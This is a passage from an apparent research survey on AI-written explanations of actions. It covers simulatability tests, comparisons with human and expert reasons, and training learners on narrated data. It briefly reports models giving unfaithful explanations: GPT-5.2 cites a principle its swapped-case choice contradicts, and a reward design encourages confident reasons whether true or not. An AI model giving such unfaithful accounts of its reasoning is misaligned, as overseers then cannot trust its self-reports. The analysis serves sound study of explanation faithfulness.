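where A(with) is the share of the model's answers that the observer predicts correctly after reading the explanation, and A(without) is the share without it. In both cases the observer sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question.

Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease, and an observer has to predict what it will decide about patients who differ in one or two respects, such as age or cholesterol. The observer is right about 80 out of 100 patients without explanations and 86 with them. The simulatability gain is the difference, 6 percentage points.

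Six points is a bigger achievement when only 20 were available than when 50 were. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

In the example, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, so the explanations corrected 30% of the observer's mistakes. A score of 100% would mean the observer could predict every answer, and a negative score would mean the explanations misled the observer.

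Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. They took the questions from seven datasets with yes-or-no style decisions, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will leave, or whether a self-driving car should swerve. The second question in each pair used a real case from the same dataset that differed from the first case in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers.

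Every model's explanations improved predictions, with a normalized gain of 11% to 36.5%. The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For two models, the team estimated that the highest possible scores were 78% and 91%. The models' explanations scored about 35%.

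Between 6% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, the model chose to swerve. The principle is a sensible reason for the first answer, and an outside narrator might well have suggested it too.

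### A model's own explanation against a stranger's

An explanation might help an observer without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible account of heart disease would remind the observer that age and chest pain matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, and measured the gain again.

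| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another family's explanation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations were better than outsiders' in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. The Gemma 3 models write no reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't have come from rereading it.

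But this advantage is small, because the outside explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what an observer learned from a model's explanation could have come from a different model. A narrator that did equally well would be almost as informative as the actor.

But each outside model in this experiment was explaining its own answer to the question, which happened to match the other model's. A real narrator often has to justify another agent's action that it would not have chosen itself, and the experiment leaves those cases out.

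The outsider's accuracy also depends on how much it has in common with the actor. Language models learn from similar text and probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so one model's reasons are a good guess at another's. A poker solver or a Search agent has much less in common with a language model. On ambiguous moves by Search agents, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 30% of cases without behaviour data and in 5% of cases with raw examples.

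### Explaining an answer already known to be correct

To get reasoning text for question-answering models, developers often give the narrator a question and its correct answer and ask why the answer is correct. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) compares such explanations with reference reasoning from two datasets, HotpotQA (with annotations called R4C) and MuSiQue. Their questions require several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film and then where that director was born.

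The rationales often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions that the narrator could answer correctly without help. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain all the failures. Common errors were leaving out a key fact, reasoning incorrectly and adding irrelevant steps.

When the narrator also received the supporting evidence, its rationales improved substantially on HotpotQA, but the improvement on MuSiQue was smaller and less consistent. So a narrator can fail to connect the right answer to the facts behind it even when it has both.

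The reference reasoning shows how the answer follows from the facts, but an actor may have reached the answer another way. If the actor made a lucky guess, an explanation that matches the reference perfectly is unfaithful. The comparison is more informative when the actor did work through the facts, because a narrator that leaves out a fact the answer depends on has not recovered the actor's reasoning.

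### Shoppers and students

When the actor is a person, an outsider's explanation can be compared with the person's own. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPeRA*, collected data for such a comparison from people shopping on Amazon. Participants installed a browser plugin and shopped as usual for four weeks. The plugin recorded what they saw and did, and after certain kinds of action it had an 8% chance of showing a pop-up that asked them to explain what they had just done. The full dataset contains 28,904 actions by 51 people, with 604 explanations.

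The shoppers answered the pop-ups on the spot, so they had little time to forget their reasons. But their answers are still self-reports and can miss influences that the shoppers never noticed.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues asked four language models to predict a shopper's next action, with and without the reasons the shopper had given earlier in the session. This resembles a simulatability test of the actor's own explanations. Without any profile of the shopper, GPT-4.1 predicted 22.1% of actions exactly with the reasons and 21.3% without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did slightly better with the reasons, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 did slightly worse, and every difference was under one percentage point. The reasons did help GPT-4.1 predict the type of action, such as whether the shopper would click, type or leave, with a score of 45.6 compared with 34.9 without them.

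This is weak evidence about the value of true reasons, because the cleaned dataset used for the experiment has only 207 explanations for 5,856 actions, or about one for every 28. The main results also score only predicted actions, not predicted reasons. A more direct test with the same data would show a narrator the page and the click, then compare its explanation with what the shopper wrote in the pop-up.

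Such a test would be useful because shopping data with model-written reasons already exist. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, had 230,965 actions by Amazon customers but no record of the customers' reasons. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the reasoning for each action, based on the action, the page where it took place, and examples from other customers who had thought aloud while shopping. The reasoning is meant to help a model predict actions, and they say it is "not intended to replicate the actual human thought process".

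The closest comparison with people's actual thoughts comes from *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026), which used recordings of ten students thinking aloud while they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software. GPT-4.1 was asked to play a novice student and write the student's next remark, for 630 remarks in all. In one condition it saw only the student's previous remark. In the other it also saw the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback.

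The researchers converted each remark into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the real and generated versions were, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.16 with little context and 0.19 with more. After a student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 produced a step-by-step solution to the whole problem, and it did the same after "Let's get the second hint".

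Extra context made GPT-4.1's generated remarks slightly more similar to the students' real ones, but also much too coherent. The generated remarks followed from what came before more closely than the real ones did, and the full context doubled this gap. GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students, who got about 36% of the steps right. Its average estimate was 69% with little context and 83% with more.

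The similarity scores are hard to interpret alone because two students at the same point in a problem might also say quite different things, and a short fragment will rarely resemble a long paragraph. GPT-4.1 was also continuing the student's talk without seeing what the student did next, so it had less information than most narrators. Knowing the action would rule out some wrong guesses, but it might not fix the excessive coherence, which grew as GPT-4.1 received more information.

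Borchers and colleagues suggest that language models learn mostly from polished solutions, which leave out the hesitation and confusion of someone still working on the problem. If so, a model explaining another agent's actions will tend to describe a hesitant or accidental click as planned. That explanation would be unfaithful even if it named the right goal.

### Expert explanations of driving

In driving, researchers can compare a narrator's explanations with those of trained human annotators. *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) contains expert annotations of 2,066 video clips, each 20 seconds long. Each clip took between half an hour and two hours to annotate. The experts recorded what the car with the camera did, what other road users did, and which actions, signals or objects caused each action. If the car stops because a van has stopped at a stop sign, the annotation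 links the car to the van and the van to the sign. More than a quarter of the clips contain a chain of at least two such links.

Every item has a type and most have a start and end time, so a program can compare a generated explanation with the annotation piece by piece if the explanation is in the same format. It can check whether there was a pedestrian, whether the light was red at that moment, and whether the experts also thought the car stopped for the light, without needing a language model to judge whether the explanation sounds right. This makes CASCADE a good reference for finding invented objects, missed causes and incomplete chains in narrated driving data.

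CASCADE is a weaker reference for the driver's real reasons. The experts worked from video, as a narrator does, and nobody reran a scene without the pedestrian to see if the car would still brake. Schmalfuss and colleagues describe the causal links as expert attributions, not causes verified by intervention. A narrator that agrees with CASCADE is therefore agreeing with other outsiders, and Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study showed that people can agree closely and still be wrong.

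However, the experts could mark a cause as unknown, and they did so 335 times. They marked about 3% of the causes of the camera car's own actions as unknown, but about 27% of the causes of other road users' actions. This is probably because the camera shows roughly what the car's driver could see, but much less of what a cyclist or another driver was reacting to. A narrator whose prompt requires a reason for every action has to name a cause even where the experts found none in the video.

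## Do learners imitate better when actions come with narrations?

A narration can misreport an actor's reasons and still help a learner copy the actor. To test whether narrations help, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same recorded actions, one with narrations and one without. Few studies make this comparison. In those that do, narrations usually help, with gains of about 0.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but in one case they cut the success rate almost in half. Other projects report much larger improvements, but they added narrations together with other new data, so their results don't show how much the narrations contributed.

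### Small models trained on a large model's reasons

Researchers earlier used model-written reasons to train small models, which are cheaper to run than large ones. Developers normally train these small models only on answers, either from people or from a large model. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) also trained them on the large model's reasons.

The narrator was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It received about ten worked examples and a new question, then wrote a reason and an answer. For example, when a question asks how much more carpet a room needs, the reason includes the formula for the area of a rectangle. The learner, a version of T5 with 220 million parameters, was more than 2,000 times smaller than PaLM.

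The learner practises two tasks, and a prefix on each input tells it whether to give the answer or the reason. With x for the question, c for the reason and a for the answer, training minimises

−log π(a | x) − λ log π(c | x)

where λ sets how much weight the reasons get. The learner doesn't write a reason before it answers, so the reasons can affect its answers only by changing the model during training. Agents that operate computers usually learn the reason and the action as one sequence instead, and Hsieh and colleagues tried this format too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on the full set of human-labelled examples.

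| Test | Answers only | Reason, then answer | Reason as a separate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 88.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| A harder version of the same task (ANLI) | 43.6 | 43.5 | 49.6 |
| Common-sense questions | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 62.6 | 63.0 | 65.5 |

When the learner was trained to write reasons as a separate task, its accuracy improved on every test, by between 1.1 and 6 percentage points. On e-SNLI, a learner trained on an eighth of the examples with reasons did better than one trained on all of the examples without them. But when the learner had to write the reason first, as most agents that learn from narrations now do, it gained at most half a point, and on two of the tests it did slightly worse than with no reasons.

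PaLM wrote its reasons without seeing the human answers. When it got a question wrong, its reason may have supported a different answer from the one the learner had to give. The reasons still helped on average, and Hsieh and colleagues think this is because the reasons contain knowledge about the task. A formula for area, for example, is useful to a learner no matter how the person who supplied the answer worked it out.

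*Fact* (2024), a later distillation method, criticizes work of this kind mainly for rarely considering the quality of the reasons, which could let irrelevant information into the training data. Hsieh and colleagues had also left the effect of that quality for future work.

### Rebuilding a computer user's thoughts

The effect of narrations can be hard to find, as in the project where He and colleagues trained an agent on 312 recordings of people using Windows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the narrations, working through each recording in order. For every action, it receives the task, the screenshot, the action and up to 50 earlier steps, including the thoughts it wrote for them. The researchers prompt it to consider what is on the screen, whether the previous action worked and how much of the task remains.

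This procedure keeps the thoughts in a recording consistent with one another, but it can also spread a mistake. If the narrator infers the wrong plan at the second step, it will treat that plan as fact when it narrates the third.

The learner was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read screenshots. He and colleagues tested it on 141 Windows tasks after training it on different data:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
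|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.9% |
| Human recordings with narrations | 17.2% |
| Claude's own attempts, ten per task | 26.2% |
| Human recordings with narrations, plus nine of Claude's actions at each step | 36.0% |

Training on the narrated human recordings raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, or about three tasks. He et al. don't report a learner trained on the same recordings without narrations, so this small gain could have come from the actions alone.

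The jump to 36.0% is mostly evidence about training on thoughts a model wrote before its own actions, rather than on explanations of a person's actions. To make the extra data, Claude looked at the screen the person had faced, wrote a thought and then chose its own action, so in nine out of ten training examples the same model produced both the thought and the action. When He and colleagues looked through the tasks that only the trained model could complete, they found that it planned better, wrote longer thoughts and did more to check and correct its work. Training on reasoning may well have caused these improvements.

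The narrator in *VideoAgentTrek*, GPT-5, gets more information about each action. It sees the screen before and after the action and gets a transcript of any speech within a minute of it. The later screen can help identify the purpose of a click, since a menu that opens was probably what the person wanted. But its prompt also requires it to summarize what changes on the screen, and the learner then has to write this text before it acts. He and colleagues forbid this kind of hindsight.

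The automatically detected actions in *VideoAgentTrek* can also be wrong. Reviewers checked 500 from unfamiliar tutorials and judged 66% correct. If that rate holds for the training data, about a third of the narrations explain an action that the person didn't perform or performed differently.

The narrated videos still helped the learner, a 7-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model. It trained on about 1.5 million steps from 39,000 videos and then on human demonstrations. It completed 14.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a more stable version of OSWorld, compared with 9.3% for a learner trained only on the demonstrations. When the limit was raised from 20 to 50 steps per task, its score rose to 15.8%, while the other learner's stayed at 9.3%. On a second test, which scores individual steps, the videos raised accuracy from 64.1% to 69.3%.

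However, the weaker learner had neither the actions nor the narrations from the videos. The comparison therefore shows that narrated video is better than no video, but not whether the actions alone would have been enough. *VideoAgentTrek* justifies the narrations by citing gains that other groups had reported from step-by-step thoughts.

### Predicting what a shopper will do next

Lu and colleagues trained learners with and without narrations, using the 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written reasons. The learner had to predict the shopper's next action exactly, including which product the shopper clicked or which words they searched for.

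| Learner | Before training | Actions only | Actions and narrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 9.3% | 15.8% |

The narrations helped all three learners, though by very different amounts. Qwen gained about 12 points from the recorded actions and another 0.6 from the narrations. Llama, the smallest and weakest of the three, gained more than 6 points from each. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller OPeRA collection, reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.0% to 35.1%.

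Narrations helped more with predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. Lu and colleagues scored these predictions with F1, which is high only if the learner finds most of the real purchases and predicts few false ones. Qwen's score rose from 26.9 to 33.9 and Llama's from 4.7 to 34.0.

These gains may not all come from training. Learners trained with narrations also received them during the test, because their input included every earlier action in the session with the reason Claude had written for it. When such a learner predicted the fourth action, its input contained a stronger model's interpretation of the first three. The other learners saw only the pages and the actions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their format makes it difficult to test a narration-trained learner without reasoning, which would separate the effect of training on narrations from the effect of having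 them in the test input.

Lu and colleagues distinguish reasoning that makes a model more accurate from reasoning that models a person's actual thinking. They wanted only the first from their narrations. For a simulated interview about why a customer left, they instead recommend training on recordings of real people thinking aloud.

### Does the narrator's ability set a limit?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shop-R1* that a learner trained this way is "inherently bounded by the reasoning capabilities" of its narrator. They use Claude's narrations only in the first stage of training. In the second stage, the learner writes its own reasons and improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards good output.

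Most of the reward depends on how closely the learner's action matches the shopper's. A smaller part depends on how confident the learner is in the words of its reason, since nobody knows the shopper's real reasons. That part encourages confident reasons whether or not they are true.

A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters predicted 16.8% of actions exactly after the narrated stage and 27.7% after reinforcement learning. The improvement was uneven:

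| Shopper's action | After narrated training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks something | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Types a search | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Leaves the site | 49.8% | 81.8% |

Most of the gain came from predicting when a shopper would leave, the only action with no further details to predict. A model one-sixth the size matched the larger model's overall accuracy of 27.7%, largely by getting 97% of the departures right. The larger model did need the narrated stage, since its accuracy fell to 4.6% without it. But that stage taught it the recorded actions as well as the reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

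None of this directly tests whether the narrator limits the learner, because the narrator was always Claude. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced PaLM with a 20-billion-parameter model as the narrator, the learner's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.0% on arithmetic and from 49.6% to 48.2% on ANLI, but hardly changed on common-sense questions. Better narrators therefore seem to write somewhat more useful reasons.

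But a learner can still outperform its narrator. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted only about 10% and 12% of the shoppers' actions, and all three learners that Lu and colleagues trained on Claude's narrations did better. The computer-use agent also finished 36.0% of its tasks, compared with 32.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Recorded actions contain information about what people do that the narrator lacks. The narrator's ability therefore limits how much the reasons can add, but it doesn't cap the learner's overall performance.

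### Why reasoning helps robots

Robotics researchers have studied what a learner gains from the extra text. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski, Chen and colleagues used pre-trained models to add reasoning to existing recordings of robots. They then trained a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements, to write this reasoning before each action.

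The reasoning in this approach includes a plan, the current subtask, the direction of movement, and the positions of objects and the gripper. If a robot has to put corn in a container, for example, the reasoning may be that the robot hasn't grasped the corn yet and must move towards it. Much of this describes the scene and the task, so it can be correct whatever the person who originally steered the robot was thinking.

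Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, compared three explanations of why such text helps:

- Learning to write it gives the model better internal representations, so that it picks up on the features of a scene that matter for acting.
- Having it in view during training makes the link between images and actions easier to learn.
- Writing it at run time gives the model more computation before it has to act.

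The experiments tested each explanation separately by changing the training. The first three robots in this table acted without writing reasoning at run time. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on actions alone. All results come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks.

| Training | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first, then actions | +5.4% |
| Reasoning as an input that the model never has to write | +2.9% |
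| Reasoning and actions as separate tasks, mixed together | +1.9% |
| Empty "thinking" tokens instead of reasoning | −3.8% |

The empty tokens gave the model extra computation but no information, and performance fell, so the content of the reasoning mattered, at least for this fairly small model of about 1 billion parameters. The first row is the best evidence that learning to write reasoning improved the model's representations, because the robot did better even when it no longer used that reasoning.

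Chen and colleagues also trained a variant that could act with or without reasoning first. In training, they put the reasoning before the action but randomly left it out of some examples. When this model acted directly in LIBERO, it did nearly as well as a model that always reasoned, succeeding in 89.4% of the standard trials compared with 90.8%. Any benefit it got from the reasoning text in those trials therefore came from training.

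With a real robot and a more varied set of tasks called Bridge, the same kind of model did better when it wrote out its reasoning. When it didn't, the robot more often reached for the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in LIBERO, which has only 90 tasks, is so repetitive that a model can memorize it, while the variety in Bridge makes it useful to work out each object's position. Reasoning also slowed the robot to about one decision per second, compared with three or four when it acted directly.

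These results partly conflict with those of Hsieh and colleagues, whose small language model did best when it learned reasons as a separate task. That format gave the robots the smallest gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that a robot model that learns both tasks at once uses different parameters for each, so the reasoning has little influence on its actions, but they leave a closer study of how the models learn to future work. Developers therefore can't assume that a format that works in one field will work in another.

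Agents that learn by trial and error benefit from explanations too. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents to predict descriptions and explanations in addition to their usual training. This helped the agents learn how things are related and what causes what, which such agents typically struggle to learn. The paper defines explanations as language that gives explicit information about useful abstractions and causal structure. Such information describes how an environment works, so it could help an agent even if no other actor had ever been there.

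### Trying the actions the expert didn't take

A narrator that sees only an expert's action has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let the learner find out. Their method, self-reflection, works as follows:

1. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the learner proposes a few other actions.
2. The program carries out the expert's action and each alternative, and records the results.
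3. The learner's own starting model receives the situation, the actions and their results. It writes an inner monologue about why the expert's action is the best.
4. The learner trains to write this monologue and then take the expert's action. Its training data also include the original demonstrations.

In one example, a shopper with a $20 budget wants a shirt. The expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the learner tries a red one for $30. The monologue can then include the fact that the red shirt costs too much.

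The learner's own starting model writes the narrations here, so an improvement can't come from a stronger model's knowledge, as it might have with PaLM or Claude. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested a version with no explanations, in which the learner first practises predicting the result of each action and then copies the expert. The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, except on the search questions, where it shows F1 scores.

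| Benchmark | Imitation only | Predicting results | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel plans (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Software tools (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Search questions (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
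| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Across three models and eight benchmarks, self-reflection beat imitation in all 24 comparisons, by 0.6 to 15 points. In WebShop, self-reflection with an eighth of the demonstrations did better than imitation with all of them.

But predicting results also beat imitation every time. Self-reflection did better than predicting results in 13 comparisons, worse in nine and the same in two. Much of its advantage over imitation may therefore come from trying other actions rather than from the explanations. The explanations seem to add most in travel planning, where a plan has to satisfy several constraints at once. All three models did best with self-reflection on that task.

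Zhang, Chen and colleagues then tested explanations without the experience, using a version of STaR, an earlier method in which a model writes reasons for answers known to be correct and trains on them. The narrator explained the expert's action without seeing any alternatives or results. In WebShop, the success rate was 47.3% with imitation, 25.0% with these explanations and 58.2% with self-reflection. In ALFWorld, the corresponding rates were 80.5%, 74.2% and 85.2%.

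They attribute the losses to reasons that may contain made-up facts, because the narrator couldn't check anything against the environment. This is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. Self-reflection training also mixes in the plain demonstrations, while the description of the STaR version mentions only examples with reasons, and this could explain part of the difference between the two.

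Including the results of alternative actions makes a monologue more accurate about the environment, but not about the expert. In ALFWorld, the demonstrations are optimal solutions supplied with the benchmark, while the learner proposes the alternatives. When it proposes an action the environment doesn't allow, the program substitutes a random one. A monologue that weighs these options therefore describes a comparison the expert probably never made. The prompt also requires the narrator to defend the expert's action even when an alternative would have worked too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that such cases are more common when there are many alternatives, and that two to four usually work best.

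The learner also faces a version of the problem that Ortega and colleagues described. The narrator could state the price of the red shirt because the program had clicked on it. When the learner writes a similar monologue in a new store, it hasn't tried the alternatives, so it has to predict or make up any results that the current page doesn't show.

### A gain shows that the reasons are useful

If a learner does better with narrations, the narrations were useful. To conclude that they were also faithful, we would need to know that false reasons would have helped less. In these studies, a narration could help whether or not it gave the actor's real reasons, by supplying a formula, locating an object, predicting what a click will do, or summarizing what a shopper has done so far. The shopping study is the clearest case because its narrations improved prediction even though nobody had designed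 them to match the shoppers' thoughts.

A reasonable objection is that a false reason should eventually mislead a learner, because it will apply in the wrong situations. Suppose a driver brakes for an amber light and the narrator says the driver braked for a pedestrian. A learner that believes the narration may drive through the next amber light if no pedestrian is there. Good performance in unfamiliar situations would then be some evidence that the reasons were right.

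The strength of this evidence depends on what the test measures. Self-reflection raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate in new ALFWorld scenarios from 63.3% to 72.7%. But ALFWorld measures whether the agent finishes its chores, and any sound reason for an action will help with that, even one that never occurred to the expert. Predicting a particular person's next action is a more informative test, because a good reason that the person didn't have could lead to the wrong prediction. In the shopping study, which used this kind of test, the most accurate learner gained only 0.6 points from narrations.

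A more direct test would use actors whose reasons are known, such as the programs that controlled the search-and-rescue agents. Their Search and Rescue strategies often produce the same move. Researchers could train one learner on those moves with the true strategy given as the reason, and another on the same moves with the other strategy given in equally fluent text. They could then test both learners in rooms where the strategies lead to different moves. If the learner trained on true reasons predicted the agent better, its advantage would have to come from the truth of the reasons, because everything else in the training data would be the same.

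## When does training on narrations make a learner worse?

Explanations of the expert's actions may have done so much harm in the WebShop experiment because they contained made-up facts. Another possible reason is that the narrator knew which action it had to defend. Text that argues for a known conclusion may be bad to learn from even if every fact in it is correct.

A narration is action-conditioned if the narrator saw the action before writing, and action-blind if the narrator saw only the situation. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in mathematics, where the correct answer takes the place of the action.

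### The same problems with and without the answer

The narrator and the learner were both Qwen3-8B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. Lee and colleagues had it solve each problem under two prompts: a blind prompt that contained only the problem, and an answer-conditioned prompt that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and kept the 935 problems that had a correct solution from each prompt. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind solutions and another on the answer-conditioned ones, with identical settings.

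Neither copy saw any answers during the tests. The table shows the percentage of problems each solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Trained on blind solutions | Trained on answer-conditioned solutions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Graduate-level science (Minerva) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
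| Olympiad-level problems (AIME) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on the blind solutions left that score almost unchanged, so the 16.2 points reflect the loss of an ability the model already had. The loss was zero on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest. The AIME test has only 60 problems, but the loss there was between 26 and 29 points in all three runs.

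The answer-conditioned solutions were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average, and training on short solutions might by itself make a learner worse. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind solution to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained a learner on the shortened set. That learner scored 95.0% on MATH-500, so length doesn't explain the damage.

In the tests, the damaged learner's solutions were about 29% longer than the blind-trained learner's. In one pair of runs, it used up its whole allowance without giving an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other learner. On the problems both answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

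### Stating the answer first

Lee and colleagues looked for a visible difference between the two sets of solutions and found one in where the answer first appears. They call a solution answer-first if it states the final answer within the first 20% of its reasoning. In a solution of 20,000 characters, that means before character 4,000. The answer-first rate of a set of solutions C is

AFR(C) = (number of solutions in C with pos < 0.2) / (number of solutions in C)

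where pos is the position of the first mention, from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end. The rate was 26.6% for the blind solutions and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. It isn't zero for blind solutions, probably because some problems are easy and because a small number such as 2 can turn up early by coincidence.

The learner trained on answer-conditioned solutions picked up the habit of stating its final answer early. Lee and colleagues measured this on MATH-500, where each learner had to work out the answer itself. The rate was 48.7% for this learner, 36.5% for the blind-trained learner and 38.7% for the original model. On the 387 problems that all three models solved, the two learners still differed by 9.4 points. Part of this gap arises because the answer-conditioned learner writes longer solutions, so the first 20% of each one contains more text. With a fixed number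 of characters as the cutoff, the gap shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

Training on narrations can make a learner worse when the narrator already knows the answer. The narrator can safely state the answer first and then justify it, but a learner that copies this pattern has to state an answer before working it out, and then tends to argue for its guess.

To test this account, the team split the 935 answer-conditioned solutions by where the answer first appears and trained a separate learner on each group. Problems with early answers might simply be different from the rest, so they also trained learners on the blind solutions to the same two groups of problems. These are MATH-500 scores from one run:

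| Group | Answer-conditioned | Blind, same problems | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early (438 problems) | 64.2 | 94.0 | 29.8 |
| Answer stated later or never (497 problems) | 86.2 | 94.8 | 8.6 |

The early group did more than three times as much damage. The two losses differ by 21.2 points in this run and by an average of 16.9 points over three runs.

Lee and colleagues then deleted the line where the answer first appears from each solution in the early group, typically about 1.4% of the text. A learner trained on the edited solutions scored 88.8%, compared with 64.2% for the unedited ones. The narrator still knew the answer when it wrote the remaining text, so most of the harm in this group came from stating the answer rather than from subtler bias in the surrounding reasoning. Some bias probably remains, since the later group also did worse than its blind counterpart.

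*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* identifies another difference between the two kinds of text. This 2026 study trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 correct responses that it had written while it could see a solution. Such responses are concise and express little uncertainty. The study concludes that copying them teaches the learner to write as if it had information it won't have, and suppresses the doubts that help a model explore and correct its errors.

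### Changing the narrator's instructions

The harmful prompt showed the narrator the answer and told it to argue towards that answer. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues still showed the narrator the answer and changed only the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 score | Loss compared with blind |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
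| Derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the loss disappeared once the narrator no longer had to argue towards the answer. The true losses in the two neutral results could be about a point larger than measured, because those results come from a memory-saving version of the training, and a blind-trained learner scored 96.2% in a single run of that version. Even then, they would be much smaller than 16.2 points.

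In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), human raters found that explanations were less faithful and severe hallucinations more common when the narrator had seen the path the car later took.

These results are compatible because the driving raters judged the text, while Lee and colleagues tested the learner. Nobody rated the mathematical solutions written under the neutral instructions, and a careful reader might find those worse too. The tasks also differ. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to derive its answer, so a narrator that has seen the answer can set it aside and solve the problem. A road scene usually allows several sensible paths, so a narrator that knows the path actually taken may be unable to derive it and have to find a justification, whatever the prompt asks for.

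### Other models, code and multiple choice

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more models, each training on its own solutions. Scores on MATH-500 fell by between 1.2 and 29.8 points. The drop was larger for models whose answer-first rate rose more when they saw the answer, with a correlation of 0.96. The team used this relationship to predict the drop for four of the models before testing them. The best prediction was 17.4 points for a model that lost 17.6, and the worst was 24.4 for one that lost 29.8. Eight models is a small sample, and the team left out a ninth because both of its trained copies broke down and rarely gave an answer.

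One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, improved from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on answer-conditioned solutions, but blind solutions to the same problems raised it to 89.7%. A developer who tested only before and after training on the answer-conditioned solutions would have seen a gain without learning that blind solutions produced a larger one. Training on blind solutions can also lower a model's score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 77.8% to 65.8% after training on its own blind solutions, and to 64.6% with the answer-conditioned ones.

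Some developers show the narrator the answer only for problems it has failed to solve, as in STaR. Lee and colleagues imitated this by taking a set of correct blind solutions, written without seeing the answer, and adding answer-conditioned solutions to the failed problems until these made up 45.8% of the data. The additions lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 to 91.2%, from 95.2% when it trained on the blind solutions alone.

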